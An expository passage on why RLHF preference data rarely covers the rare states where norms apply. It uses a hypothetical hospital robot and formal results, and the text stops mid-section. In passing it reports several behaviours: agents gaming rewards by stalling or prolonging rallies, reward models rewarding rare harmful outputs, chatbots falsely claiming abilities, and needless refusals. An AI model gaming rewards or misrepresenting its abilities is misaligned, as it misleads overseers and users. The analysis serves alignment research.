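# Why norm violations concentrate in rare states that preference data seldom covers

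## Background: how agents learn norms from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI agent on people's judgements of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, and a programmer has to write the rule that assigns it. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that helps around the house, and collects cases of faulty rewards, such as those that led agents to quit a game early to avoid losing points. RLHF replaces the hand-written rule with a learned one. People compare pairs of behaviours, a neural network learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the agent trains on those predictions. Developers have applied the method to simulated robots,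 games, image generators and, most visibly, chatbots.

People can judge only a small part of what an agent does. If they judge a random sample, they see mostly ordinary situations, but many rules of conduct matter only in unusual ones. An agent might therefore behave well in the situations people judged often and break rules in those they rarely saw, which is the claim that norm violations concentrate in rare states. Testing this claim requires defining "norm", "rare" and "concentrate" carefully and knowing something about how the training works.

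### From comparisons to a policy

A *state* is the situation in which an agent acts, and a *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the terms with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are switching the heater on or off, and one possible policy is to switch it on whenever the room is below 70°F. For a robot that carries supplies around a hospital, the state includes its position and the people near it, and the action is its next movement. For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the reply. The policy for the robot or the chatbot is usually a neural network.

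The procedure in its modern form goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who trained agents to play Atari games and to move simulated robot bodies. Three processes ran side by side:

1. The policy acted in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more predicted reward.
2. The system cut clips of one to two seconds from the agent's behaviour and showed them in pairs to a person, who marked one as better, called them equal, or declined to compare them.
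3. A second network, the *reward model*, learned from all the answers so far to score behaviour.

Each pair put to a person is a *query*, and the stored answers are the *preference data*. To turn answers into scores, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If the reward model gives behaviours A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

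$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

A clip's score is the sum of the scores of its steps. If two clips have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to about 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts the network to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model assigns to each recorded choice. Christiano and colleagues also built in a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better.

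The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. The network is fitted only to behaviours that somebody compared, and it extrapolates the scores of all others, accurately or not.

The policy then trains to maximise the score. With language models, developers start from a network that already writes well, and they subtract a penalty for moving away from it:

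$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here π is the policy, s a state, a an action, and the last term measures how far the policy's choices differ from those of the starting model. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model. Lambert describes the full procedure for a chatbot as three steps: teach the model to follow instructions, collect comparisons and fit a reward model, and optimise against that reward model. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes imitation of chosen examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A chatbot's conduct in a rare state therefore depends on more than preference data.

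The method is attractive because it takes little human time. The agents in the 2017 experiments received feedback on less than 1% of their interactions. On the simulated robots, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning, and contractors needed three to five seconds for each. This works because the reward model generalises from clips people judged to clips they never saw. How reliably it generalises to a particular state depends partly on *coverage*, meaning how much of the training data falls on that state. On most Atari games, human answers worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. Christiano and colleagues gave uneven coverage as one possible reason, since contractors worked at irregular rates, which may have left labels "overly concentrated in narrow parts of state space".

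A comparison also carries less information than it may seem to. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer is often just the better of the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong. Suppose two clips both show the hospital robot driving through a group of doctors at work, once fast and once slowly. A sensible judge picks the slow one. The preference data then slightly favors driving slowly through doctors and gives no sign that the robot should have stayed out. If the judge refuses to compare the clips, the 2017 procedure drops the pair, so the data contains nothing about either clip.

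### What makes a rule a norm

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a given context, provided that enough members of a community follow it and demand that of each other. Queuing for coffee is a norm because people demand it of one another. Putting milk in coffee is a widespread preference, since many people do it but don't demand it of others.

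Context is an essential part of the definition. When Malle and colleagues asked people what one ought to do in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the norms people named applied to only one scene. This preliminary finding supports the view that norms depend on context, but because the scenes were everyday ones, it leaves open how often those contexts are rare.

Logicians have a compact notation for the same idea. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler write O(α|β) for "α is obligatory when β". A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, and a permission often works as an exception to an obligation. An agent violates O(α|β) if it doesn't do α when β holds. The hospital robot might be obliged to keep to the right-hand side of corridors, except when a trolley blocks the right, and to give way whenever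 an emergency team needs the space.

Some norms, which philosophers call contrary-to-duty obligations, apply only once an agent has broken another norm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives everyday examples, such as that you should apologise if you have hurt your friend and must pay a fine if you return library books late. Similarly, a robot that is already in the emergency team's way should back out by the shortest route, but it can learn this only from states that a well-behaved robot would hardly ever enter.

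Preferences for better work, such as faster deliveries and smoother turns, are matters of degree and apply in nearly every state, so almost any comparison contains some evidence about them. A norm separates acceptable acts from unacceptable ones under a particular condition, and only a comparison made under that condition bears on it directly. Norms also vary in strength (people frown on some acts and forbid others), and they can conflict. But a reward model combines speed, smoothness and every norm into one number, which the policy then maximises. Neufeld and colleagues note that reinforcement learning agents put high reward above everything else and so quite often learn behaviour that violates human norms.

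An agent can break a conditional norm only where the norm applies, so every failure to give way to an emergency team happens during an emergency. This is true by definition and isn't evidence about training. The claim that violations concentrate in rare states is informative only if it compares how often agents break the norms that apply in rare states with how often they break the norms that apply in common ones.

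### The robot and the emergency team

The hospital robot has a real counterpart. UC San Diego's *This System Helps Robots Better Navigate Emergency Rooms* reports that clinicians told researchers there over several years that robots would help an emergency department most by delivering supplies. To do this, the robots have to keep clear of staff who are treating a patient in critical condition. The team's navigation system estimates how serious a scene is from how many people cluster together and how quickly and abruptly they move. At the time of the report, the team had tested it only in simulation. The training data came from more than 700 online videos, mostly documentaries and reality shows such as "Trauma: Life in the ER", which had in effect already been edited to leave out uneventful hours.

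Now take an invented robot whose makers use no such filter. It meets an emergency team once in 10,000 steps. The makers collect 20,000 comparisons, each about a state drawn at random from the robot's working life. On average two of the 20,000 will show an emergency, and the chance that none does is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{20{,}000} \approx e^{-2} \approx 13.5\%$$

With 5,500 comparisons, the number in the Atari experiments, the chance of missing the emergency would be about 58%. Reducing that chance to 1% would take about 46,000 comparisons. These figures are optimistic because they assume independent draws. Real emergencies last many consecutive steps, so if the makers took their comparisons from a handful of recorded shifts, they could easily have picked shifts without an emergency. A comparison that does show an emergency helps only if the robot gives way in one clip and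 fails to in the other.

### Rare, high-stakes and out-of-distribution states

People tend to describe the emergency as an "edge case", a phrase that runs together three separate properties. A state is *rare* if it seldom occurs. It is *high-stakes* if one wrong action there does serious or irreversible harm. It is *out-of-distribution* if the training data contains no state of that kind. Each can occur without the others:

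| State | Rare? | High-stakes? | Out-of-distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A corridor closed for floor polishing, with a couple of examples in the data; a wrong turn costs a minute | Yes | No | No |
| Passing a patient on crutches, many times a day and often in the data; a collision can break a hip | No | Yes | No |
| Any corridor after the hospital repaints its floors an unfamiliar colour; a confused robot stops and waits for a porter | No | No | Yes |

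The emergency is rare and high-stakes. It may also be out-of-distribution for the preference data, since 20,000 random comparisons have a 13.5% chance of missing it. Evidence about one of these properties does not carry over to another. For example, an experiment in which a robot fails after the floors change colour is evidence of a weakness to unfamiliar inputs, but not of how the robot handles familiar inputs that are infrequent.

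A state can be scarce in the training data yet common once training has changed the agent. Such a state is *rare in the data only*. Christiano and colleagues encountered this problem when they gathered all their comparisons at the start of training. On the game Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. An untrained player seldom keeps a rally going, so the early comparisons can have contained few long rallies, but the trained agent spent its time in them. Pong involved no norms, and a program that knew the true score answered in place of a person, but the mechanism does not depend on whether norms or people are involved. The researchers' remedy was to keep asking for comparisons as the agent learned, so that the comparisons covered its new behaviour.

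The emergency team is *rare in the world*. It appears once in 10,000 steps both before and after training, so 20,000 fresh comparisons drawn from the newest version of the robot will yield about two more examples. Collecting more comparisons does little unless someone looks for emergencies or stages them. Such a state will never contribute many incidents, so it can matter only through the harm each one does.

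### Rate and share

Saying that norm violations "concentrate" in rare states can mean two things, and each needs separate evidence. It can mean that the rate of violation per state is higher in rare states than in common ones, or that rare states account for most of the violations or most of the harm.

It is easy to get a yes to one and a no to the other. Let p be the fraction of steps that fall in rare states, v_rare the rate of violation there, and v_common the rate elsewhere. The share of all violations that happens in rare states is

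$$\frac{p\, v_{\text{rare}}}{p\, v_{\text{rare}} + (1-p)\, v_{\text{common}}}$$

Suppose the robot fails to give way in half of its emergency steps and commits a small breach, such as blocking a doorway, in one of every thousand ordinary steps. Its violation rate is then 500 times as high in emergencies. But over a million steps, 100 of them emergencies, it commits 50 violations in emergencies and about 1,000 elsewhere, so emergencies account for about 5% of the total. If blocking an emergency team is 100 times as bad as blocking a doorway, emergencies account for about 83% of the harm, but if it is less than 20 times as bad, most of the harm comes from ordinary steps.

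Different kinds of evidence are needed to estimate different parts of this sum. A researcher who stages a thousand emergencies in a simulator can measure v_rare quite well but not the share, because the researcher chose how often emergencies occur. A hospital's incident log can show what fraction of reported incidents involved an emergency team, but v_rare can't be calculated from it unless someone also counted the emergencies in which the robot got out of the way.

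## Why the situations that test norms are missing from the data

A random sample of an agent's behaviour leaves out rare states of every kind, and most of these have nothing to do with norms. The specific concern about norms rests on an argument that ordinary states provide little evidence about which norm an agent has learned, no matter how many of them people judge.

### Rules that agree in every common state

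*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the argument with the trolley problem, in which a train is about to hit some people and the driver can divert it onto another track, where it may hit others. A consequentialist driver, who judges acts by their results, diverts the train whenever that means fewer people come to harm. A deontologist driver judges acts by duties and prohibitions and, in this simple version, never steers the train into anyone who was safe.

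| Who is on the tracks | Consequentialist | Deontologist |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody on the current track | Stay | Stay |
| Somebody on the current track, nobody on the other | Divert | Divert |
| Fewer people on the current track than on the other | Stay | Stay |
| More people on the current track than on the other, but somebody on both | Divert | Stay |

Reddy and colleagues imagine a training environment in which only the first three rows are common. Bayes' rule shows how little a person's answers reveal there. If C and D stand for the two rules, then

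$$\frac{P(C \mid \text{answers})}{P(D \mid \text{answers})} = \frac{P(C)}{P(D)} \prod_i \frac{P(\text{answer}_i \mid C)}{P(\text{answer}_i \mid D)}$$

In the first three rows, both rules predict the same answer, so every factor in the product is 1 and even a million answers would not change the odds. In the last row, suppose the person answers at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed. The answer then matches the person's real rule 95% of the time, so a single answer shifts the odds by a factor of 19. Reddy and colleagues use the example to motivate ReQueST, an algorithm that generates unlikely but informative states for people to evaluate.

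The hospital robot's designers face the same difficulty. The rules "take the shortest clear path" and "take the shortest clear path, but stay out of an emergency team's working space" produce identical behaviour when there is no emergency. They also agree in many emergencies, because the shortest path may lie elsewhere or the team may leave no gap to drive through. Emergencies make up one step in 10,000. If only one emergency in five leaves a gap on the robot's shortest path, the two rules differ in one step in 50,000.

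The literature mostly assumes, rather than measures, how often tasks and norms agree in practice. In *HAVA*, Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) built a system that combines written safety rules with social norms learned from human behaviour, and they expected the two sources to permit at least one common action in most states. This design assumption concerns two kinds of norm rather than tasks and norms, and two sources can permit the same action without recommending it. They also point out that when a network stores norms in its parameters, nobody can verify that it has learned all the important ones.

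The argument from agreement applies only to norms that seldom conflict with the task. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) uses a game in which a merchant earns points for gathering wood and ore, and one of the norms studied forbids taking wood. The task and this norm conflict at every tree, so almost any comparison of merchants near trees would reveal the norm.

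### Obligations that wait for a trigger

To train agents on conditional norms, Neufeld and colleagues turn each norm into a formula, "if β, then α", that must hold at every step. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so an agent satisfies the formula at every step where β doesn't occur. When the researchers rewarded agents for compliance, the agents earned the reward for each of these steps and learned to stall.

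In one worked example, the merchant gets 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for each one it delivers to market. The reward for compliance would have to exceed about 103 points per step to make obeying the ban on wood worthwhile, but it would have to be below about 60 to stop the merchant from lingering in a bandit area to collect it. No reward meets both conditions, so the researchers penalised violations instead. Penalties remove the reason to stall, but an agent that never encounters the trigger in training is never penalised, so it can't learn from the penalty.

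Some obligations also have deadlines. Neufeld and colleagues distinguish norms that require an agent to keep doing something until a deadline from norms that require it to do something at least once before then. A one- or two-second clip of the kind used in 2017 will rarely show whether a robot returned a borrowed trolley by the end of a shift, so the data may include the event that triggered the obligation but not the breach.

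Situations that trigger contrary-to-duty obligations, such as the hospital robot's duty to back out of the emergency team's way, are rarer still. If the robot gets in the way in one emergency out of ten, the rule for backing out applies only once in 100,000 steps. A random sample of 20,000 comparisons then has an 82% chance of containing no such state. If training cuts the failures to one emergency in a hundred, that chance rises to 98%.

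But a conditional norm can apply often. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), an account of later work by the same group, gives the example that vehicles must stop when pedestrians are at a crossing, a situation a city driver faces many times a day. Even a duty that follows a breach can come up often, such as slowing down to open more space ahead when the vehicle behind is too close. The shortage of data affects norms with rare triggers, and nobody has measured what fraction of norms those are.

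### Comparisons from a well-behaved agent

Developers usually draw queries from what the agent already does. Lambert recommends collecting preference data from the current family of models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic collected its last batch of comparisons from chatbots that it updated roughly every week. Fresh queries help with states that are rare in the data but common in the agent's behavior, such as the long rallies in Pong. But as the agent improves, they also show people fewer norm violations.

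Suppose developers collect N comparisons, a fraction p of them show a state where the norm applies, and the agent breaks the norm there with probability q. If the two behaviours in a pair are independent, the expected number of pairs that set a breach against compliance is

$$N \cdot p \cdot 2q(1-q)$$

With 20,000 comparisons and one emergency in 10,000 steps, a robot that blocks the team half the time produces about one comparison between blocking the team and giving way. If it blocks the team only 1% of the time, the makers need about 500,000 comparisons to expect one. This scarcity is partly a sign of success, since a robot that gives way 99% of the time needs less teaching. It becomes a problem if later training pushes the robot to deliver faster, because the reward model has almost no examples showing that blocking the team is wrong.

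Real pairs contrast even less often than the formula suggests. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that annotators preferred a safe reply to an unsafe one in 18% of Meta's safety comparisons, while both replies were safe in 47% and both were unsafe in 35%. Overall, about 44% of the replies were unsafe, so independent draws would have produced a contrast in about 49% of pairs. Some of the gap exists because Meta left out pairs in which annotators preferred the unsafe reply. The rest suggests that a model tends to handle the same request the same way each time, so sampling it again often adds no contrast.

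Safety training can make the problem worse. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), researchers sampled preference pairs from a model they had already trained to reason about safety policies. An automated grader found that the "rejected" reasoning followed the policies nearly as well as the "selected" reasoning, so the pairs offered little contrast for preference training. Some developers now produce the missing violations on purpose. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report on one of its language models, Nvidia elicited unsafe replies to harmful requests and needless refusals of safe ones, then used both as rejected answers. This gives nearly every pair a contrast, but it covers only the requests that someone thought to include.

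Cost and ethics limit which situations developers can stage. A hospital would be wrong to delay a real resuscitation to test whether a robot gets out of the way. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, calls comprehensive coverage "economically infeasible". Meta collected roughly a million comparisons for Llama 2, but if emergencies were as rare in that data as they are for the robot, at one in 10,000, only about 100 comparisons would involve one.

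Some cases also need judges with special knowledge. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that one annotator scored two requests for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safeguards at 100 and 0 out of 100 for harm, although both asked for much the same thing in different technical language. The researchers attribute the gap to the wording, and a judge who knew how reactors work would have relied on it less.

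### Practice on rules that don't matter

Human communities also have few chances to see their most important rules tested. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, argue that "silly" rules help make up for this. They call a rule *important* if one person's compliance directly benefits someone else, and *silly* if it doesn't, however much the rule means to the people who follow it. Their example comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, who keep their arrows warm in smoke and even smoke the feathers. On nine foraging trips in one season, the men carried 402 arrows and used nine. Others in the village mock the one man who makes his arrows differently.

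The researchers simulated groups of 100 agents who do not know how many fellow members punish rule-breaking. In each interaction, a would-be offender obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point from obedience and loses 1 from a violation. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses points but still learns whether the bystander punishes. Membership is worthwhile only if more than half of the group are punishers, and agents leave once they believe it no longer is. Interactions over silly rules are added to the important ones, so when they make up 90% of the total, agents see ten bystanders for every important interaction.

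The simulations covered 1,000 groups for each setting:

- When 60% of members were punishers and agents were already confident of this, silly rules only added the cost of signalling a willingness to punish. At a cost of 0.02 points per interaction, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly.
- When the share of punishers stayed at 60% but agents lost confidence in it, cheap silly rules helped. About 75% of the groups with 90% silly interactions survived for 250 timesteps, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members.
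- When the share of punishers really fell to 40%, so that leaving was the right choice, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner.

Frequent trivial cases can therefore provide evidence about rare serious ones, but this relies on the model's assumption that anyone who punishes one kind of breach punishes every kind. The evidence is also about whether a community enforces its rules, so an observer still has to find out which rules matter most. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an AI system might treat every rule it sees enforced as equally important, which would work well "in ordinary circumstances" and badly when obeying all the rules has serious drawbacks. As in the trolley example, the mistaken view and the correct one lead to different actions only in unusual states.

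*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a silly rule also helps agents that have to learn everything from experience. The agents moved around a grid and ate berries of 24 colours, each worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous, but the poison took effect only 100 steps later, after which every berry was worth 1 point. The delay made it very hard for an agent to work out which berry had poisoned it.

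Agents could also fire a "punishing beam", which took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. One set of groups had no rules. In another, eating the poisonous berry marked an agent by making it appear a different colour to the others, and anyone who hit a marked agent received 35 points, a net gain of 15. The remaining groups had the same rule plus a ban on eating berries of one harmless colour, with the same marking and payoffs.

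The extra ban helped agents learn to punish violations and to obey faster and more stably, and it led to better outcomes in the middle stages of learning. The likely reason is that agents got more practice at punishing. If beginners eat colours at random, banning two of the 24 colours instead of one doubles the number of offenders they can learn to punish. The 2022 journal version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, concludes that apparently pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce and comply with norms in general.

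In this experiment, the skill that transferred was finding a marked agent and hitting it, which both rules required. The environment supplied the marks, so no agent had to infer the rules. By analogy, a hospital robot that often gives way to cleaners may get better at clearing a corridor, which would help in an emergency, but it would not learn from this that an emergency team has priority over an urgent delivery.

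Language models can also learn norms from their original training text, which describes many of them, including norms for rare events. *Reading the Room* (2026) tested whether models can learn norms from a community, and it used 48 silly, invented norms because compliance with a familiar one might have come from what a model already knew. A chatbot may therefore know a norm that is missing from its preference data, while a robot trained from scratch has only the preference data to learn from.

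### What preference datasets contain

Public datasets allow a partial check on these arguments. The most thoroughly studied is Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF). Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, found that about 73% of it concerns helpfulness, with topics such as cooking and holidays. The other 27% or so concerns harmlessness. That share is so large because Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful replies, so it does not measure how often ordinary users make such requests.

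The deliberate search brought unusual requests into the data, but good answers to them remained scarce. Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 of the replies that annotators had preferred as more harmless. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the model declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and annotators had picked them because the alternative was worse. Acceptable answers to provocations therefore make up about 3% of the whole dataset. The dataset also doesn't record severity, so a question about what someone would write in alphabet soup has the same weight as one about a violent crime.

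*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) later counted the pairs in which annotators preferred a safe reply to an unsafe one. It used a language model to label 49,388 pairs from HH-RLHF and 43,452 from PKU-SafeRLHF, another public safety dataset. Only 8.0% of the HH-RLHF pairs and 16.0% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs qualified. In HH-RLHF the rejected reply was usually safe too (87.2% of pairs), while in PKU-SafeRLHF the chosen reply was usually unsafe (82.2%). These percentages aren't directly comparable with the audit by Chehbouni and colleagues, who read the replies themselves and looked at a different selection.

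Even when one reply in a pair follows a norm and the other breaks it, the pair helps only if the judge prefers the reply that follows it. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) distinguish a dataset's *measurable* preferences, the ways in which its paired replies differ, from its *expressed* preferences, the differences that predict which reply people chose. They trained a network to summarise how the replies in each pair differ, had a language model describe the resulting features in words, and estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen, controlling for length.

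On LMArena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered the chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect of any feature there. When Movva and colleagues inspected the strongest examples, they found replies that correctly refused toxic requests but lost to unsafe replies. Among HH-RLHF annotators, by contrast, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered a reply's chance of winning by 14 points. Developers who mix the two datasets therefore train a reward model on contradictory judgments about harmful requests.

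LMArena's data included the unusual requests, and the responses in each pair differed, so coverage was not the main problem. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the most affected pairs and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, to 46.2%, and its other abilities did not suffer. A small number of comparisons about unusual requests can therefore matter a great deal, and collecting more of them from the same voters would have made the model worse.

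Reward models don't reproduce all the labels they train on either. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) found that a reward model trained on HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs scored the rejected reply higher in 26% of them. A separate language model also tended to pick the rejected reply in those pairs, which suggests that many of the labels were doubtful or the choices ambiguous.

Ghafouri and colleagues ask whether such labels express stable preferences. Within each of two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, they compared scores that the same person gave to the same or similar material. The scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, which the researchers counted as inconsistent, in 20% of the PRISM pairs and 36% of the PluriHarms pairs. The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem because it includes prompts whose meanings differed enough to justify different scores. Among PluriHarms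 prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, about 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points.

The more consistent half of PluriHarms annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, and leaving out the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better than another. But they found instability even in the most ordinary material, including a person who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Unstable judgement therefore affects common states as well as rare ones, but it does more damage in the rare ones. If there are only two labels about emergencies, random errors can't cancel out as they largely do over thousands of labels about greetings.

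### Honesty, a norm that always applies

If rarity were the whole explanation, people's judgements should teach agents the norms that apply all the time. Honesty is a good test because a chatbot can break it in nearly any reply that states a fact, and most conversations include such replies.

The datasets don't support this prediction. Movva and colleagues found that in HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered a reply's chance of winning by 14 percentage points. Replies differed in this way in 23% of pairs, so the difference wasn't rare. Part of the penalty is reasonable, because a vague reply to a question the model could have answered is unhelpful. But a reward model can't easily separate that fault from an honest admission of ignorance. Movva and colleagues warn that a model may learn to avoid expressing uncertainty, and they connect this to earlier findings that training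 on HH-RLHF makes models overconfident.

On LMArena, a chatbot lost only 3 points for falsely claiming it could generate images when its rival said it couldn't. Chatbots lost about ten times as many points for refusals. Voters gave the false claim little weight even though the situation was common and they could often have caught the falsehood, since no image would appear.

Honesty also doesn't meet the condition that the argument from agreement depends on. When the judge already knows the answer, the truthful reply is also the one that pleases the judge. The two replies differ when the judge holds a false belief or can't check a claim, and people consult chatbots largely about things they don't know. More comparisons of the same kind would only reinforce the reward model's higher scores for confident answers. Judges with the time and sources to check each claim could correct this without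 a search for rare states.

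## Mathematical results on learning rewards from thin data

Even judges who know a norm well answer somewhat unpredictably, which limits how much a handful of comparisons can reveal. Suppose people prefer giving way to an emergency team over blocking it 90% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the true difference between the two scores is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 points. If a reward model estimates this difference from n comparisons, its standard error, meaning the typical size of its mistake, is roughly

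$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

where p is the chance that a judge prefers giving way. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.03. With two, it is about 2.4, as large as the difference itself.

The formula assumes many comparisons, so it is only a rough guide at n = 2. Both answers favour giving way 81% of the time, which makes the best-fitting difference infinite. They split 18% of the time, which makes the difference zero, and both favour blocking the team 1% of the time. The robot's makers would need about 44 comparisons of this kind to reduce the standard error to half a point. With one emergency in 10,000 steps, that means about 440,000 random comparisons.

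Near-unanimous judgements cause a further difficulty, because small differences in probability near 0% or 100% correspond to large differences in score. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which people prefer A to B 99% of the time and B to C only 2% of the time. Two reward models learn the 2% figure exactly, but one estimates the 99% figure about one percentage point too low and the other about one point too high. The first then predicts a 50% chance that people prefer A to C, and the second predicts more than 95%. So a reward model can learn that blocking an emergency team and delaying urgent blood are both terrible and still be unreliable about which is worse.

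A single unlucky label can also mislead the learner. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) shows this for methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In its first example, a choice among three options, the data covers the best option well but contains only one comparison involving a poor one. If the poor option is one point worse than its rival, a judge still prefers it 27% of the time. With a probability of at least 1/(e(1+e)), or about 10%, DPO and two related methods learn a policy that falls more than 0.15 short of the best available, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Neither a larger dataset in which the poor option remains this scarce nor the penalty for moving away from the starting model removes the problem. In a second example, the misleading label counts against a good option. The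 starting model already has the best policy, and training on that one label makes it worse.

### Average error and regret

Suppose the developers collect enough labels to make the reward model accurate on average. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, asked when this guarantees a good policy. They measure a policy's quality by its *regret*, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. Let D be the distribution of state–action pairs in the training data, R the true reward and R̂ the learned one. D is *safe*, for a permitted error ε and a permitted regret L, if every R̂ that satisfies

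$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\frac{|\hat R(s,a)-R(s,a)|}{\operatorname{range} R}\right] \le \epsilon$$

leads to regret below L whenever a policy is optimal for R̂. One bad reward model that meets the error limit is enough to make D unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it.

The definition allows some good news. If D gives every state–action pair a positive probability, it is safe for a small enough ε. Fluri and colleagues prove that the following is small enough:

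$$\epsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{range} J}{\operatorname{range} R}\cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a)\cdot L$$

Here J is a policy's total reward, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The range of J is the gap between the best and worst policies, and the range of R is the gap between the best and worst single steps. The bound is tight up to a factor of √2, so no proof could relax it much.

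For the hospital robot, the range terms are most favourable when (1−γ) × range J / range R equals 1. In that case, if the rarest state–action pair makes up 0.0001 of the data and L is 0.1, the average error must stay below 0.0001 × 0.1/√2, or about 0.000007 of the reward's range. The limit is so low because the average weights each error by how often its state–action pair appears in the data. A reward model that is completely wrong about the rarest pair but perfect everywhere else has an average error of 0.0001, about 14 times the limit.

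Proposition 3.3 is a negative result for developers who fix ε in advance. If some policy has regret of at least L, and the state–action pairs it visits have a combined probability below ε under the data distribution D, then D is unsafe. The proof changes the true reward only on the pairs this policy visits, giving each of them the highest possible reward. The altered reward model is wrong on less than a fraction ε of the data, so its average error is below ε. The bad policy now earns the maximum reward at every step, so it is optimal for the altered model.

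Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot trained to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions. Harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space are probably very rare in the data, so a reward model could score them highly with almost no increase in its average error.

Corollary 3.4 extends the argument to cases where no data distribution is safe. It requires at least 1/ε policies, each with regret of at least L, no two of which visit the same state–action pair. If ε is 0.01, a hundred harmful answer styles are enough. Their shares of the data add up to at most 100%, so at least one style has a share of 1% or less, and a reward model can be wrong about that style while its average error on the data stays low. Adding examples of that style lowers the shares of the others.

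A version of the result covers RLHF with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. It applies if, for every prompt, the starting model gives a low enough probability to at least one bad response. The result holds for any distribution of prompts, so developers cannot avoid the problem by choosing different ones.

### Rare responses and rare emergencies

These results mostly concern states and actions that are rare in the data only. With the penalty weight β from the RLHF objective, the optimal policy multiplies the starting model's probabilities by an exponential factor:

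$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$$

Suppose a harmful reply has a probability of one in 10,000, and the reward model wrongly scores it one point above every other reply. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the harmful reply's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and raises its probability to 69%.

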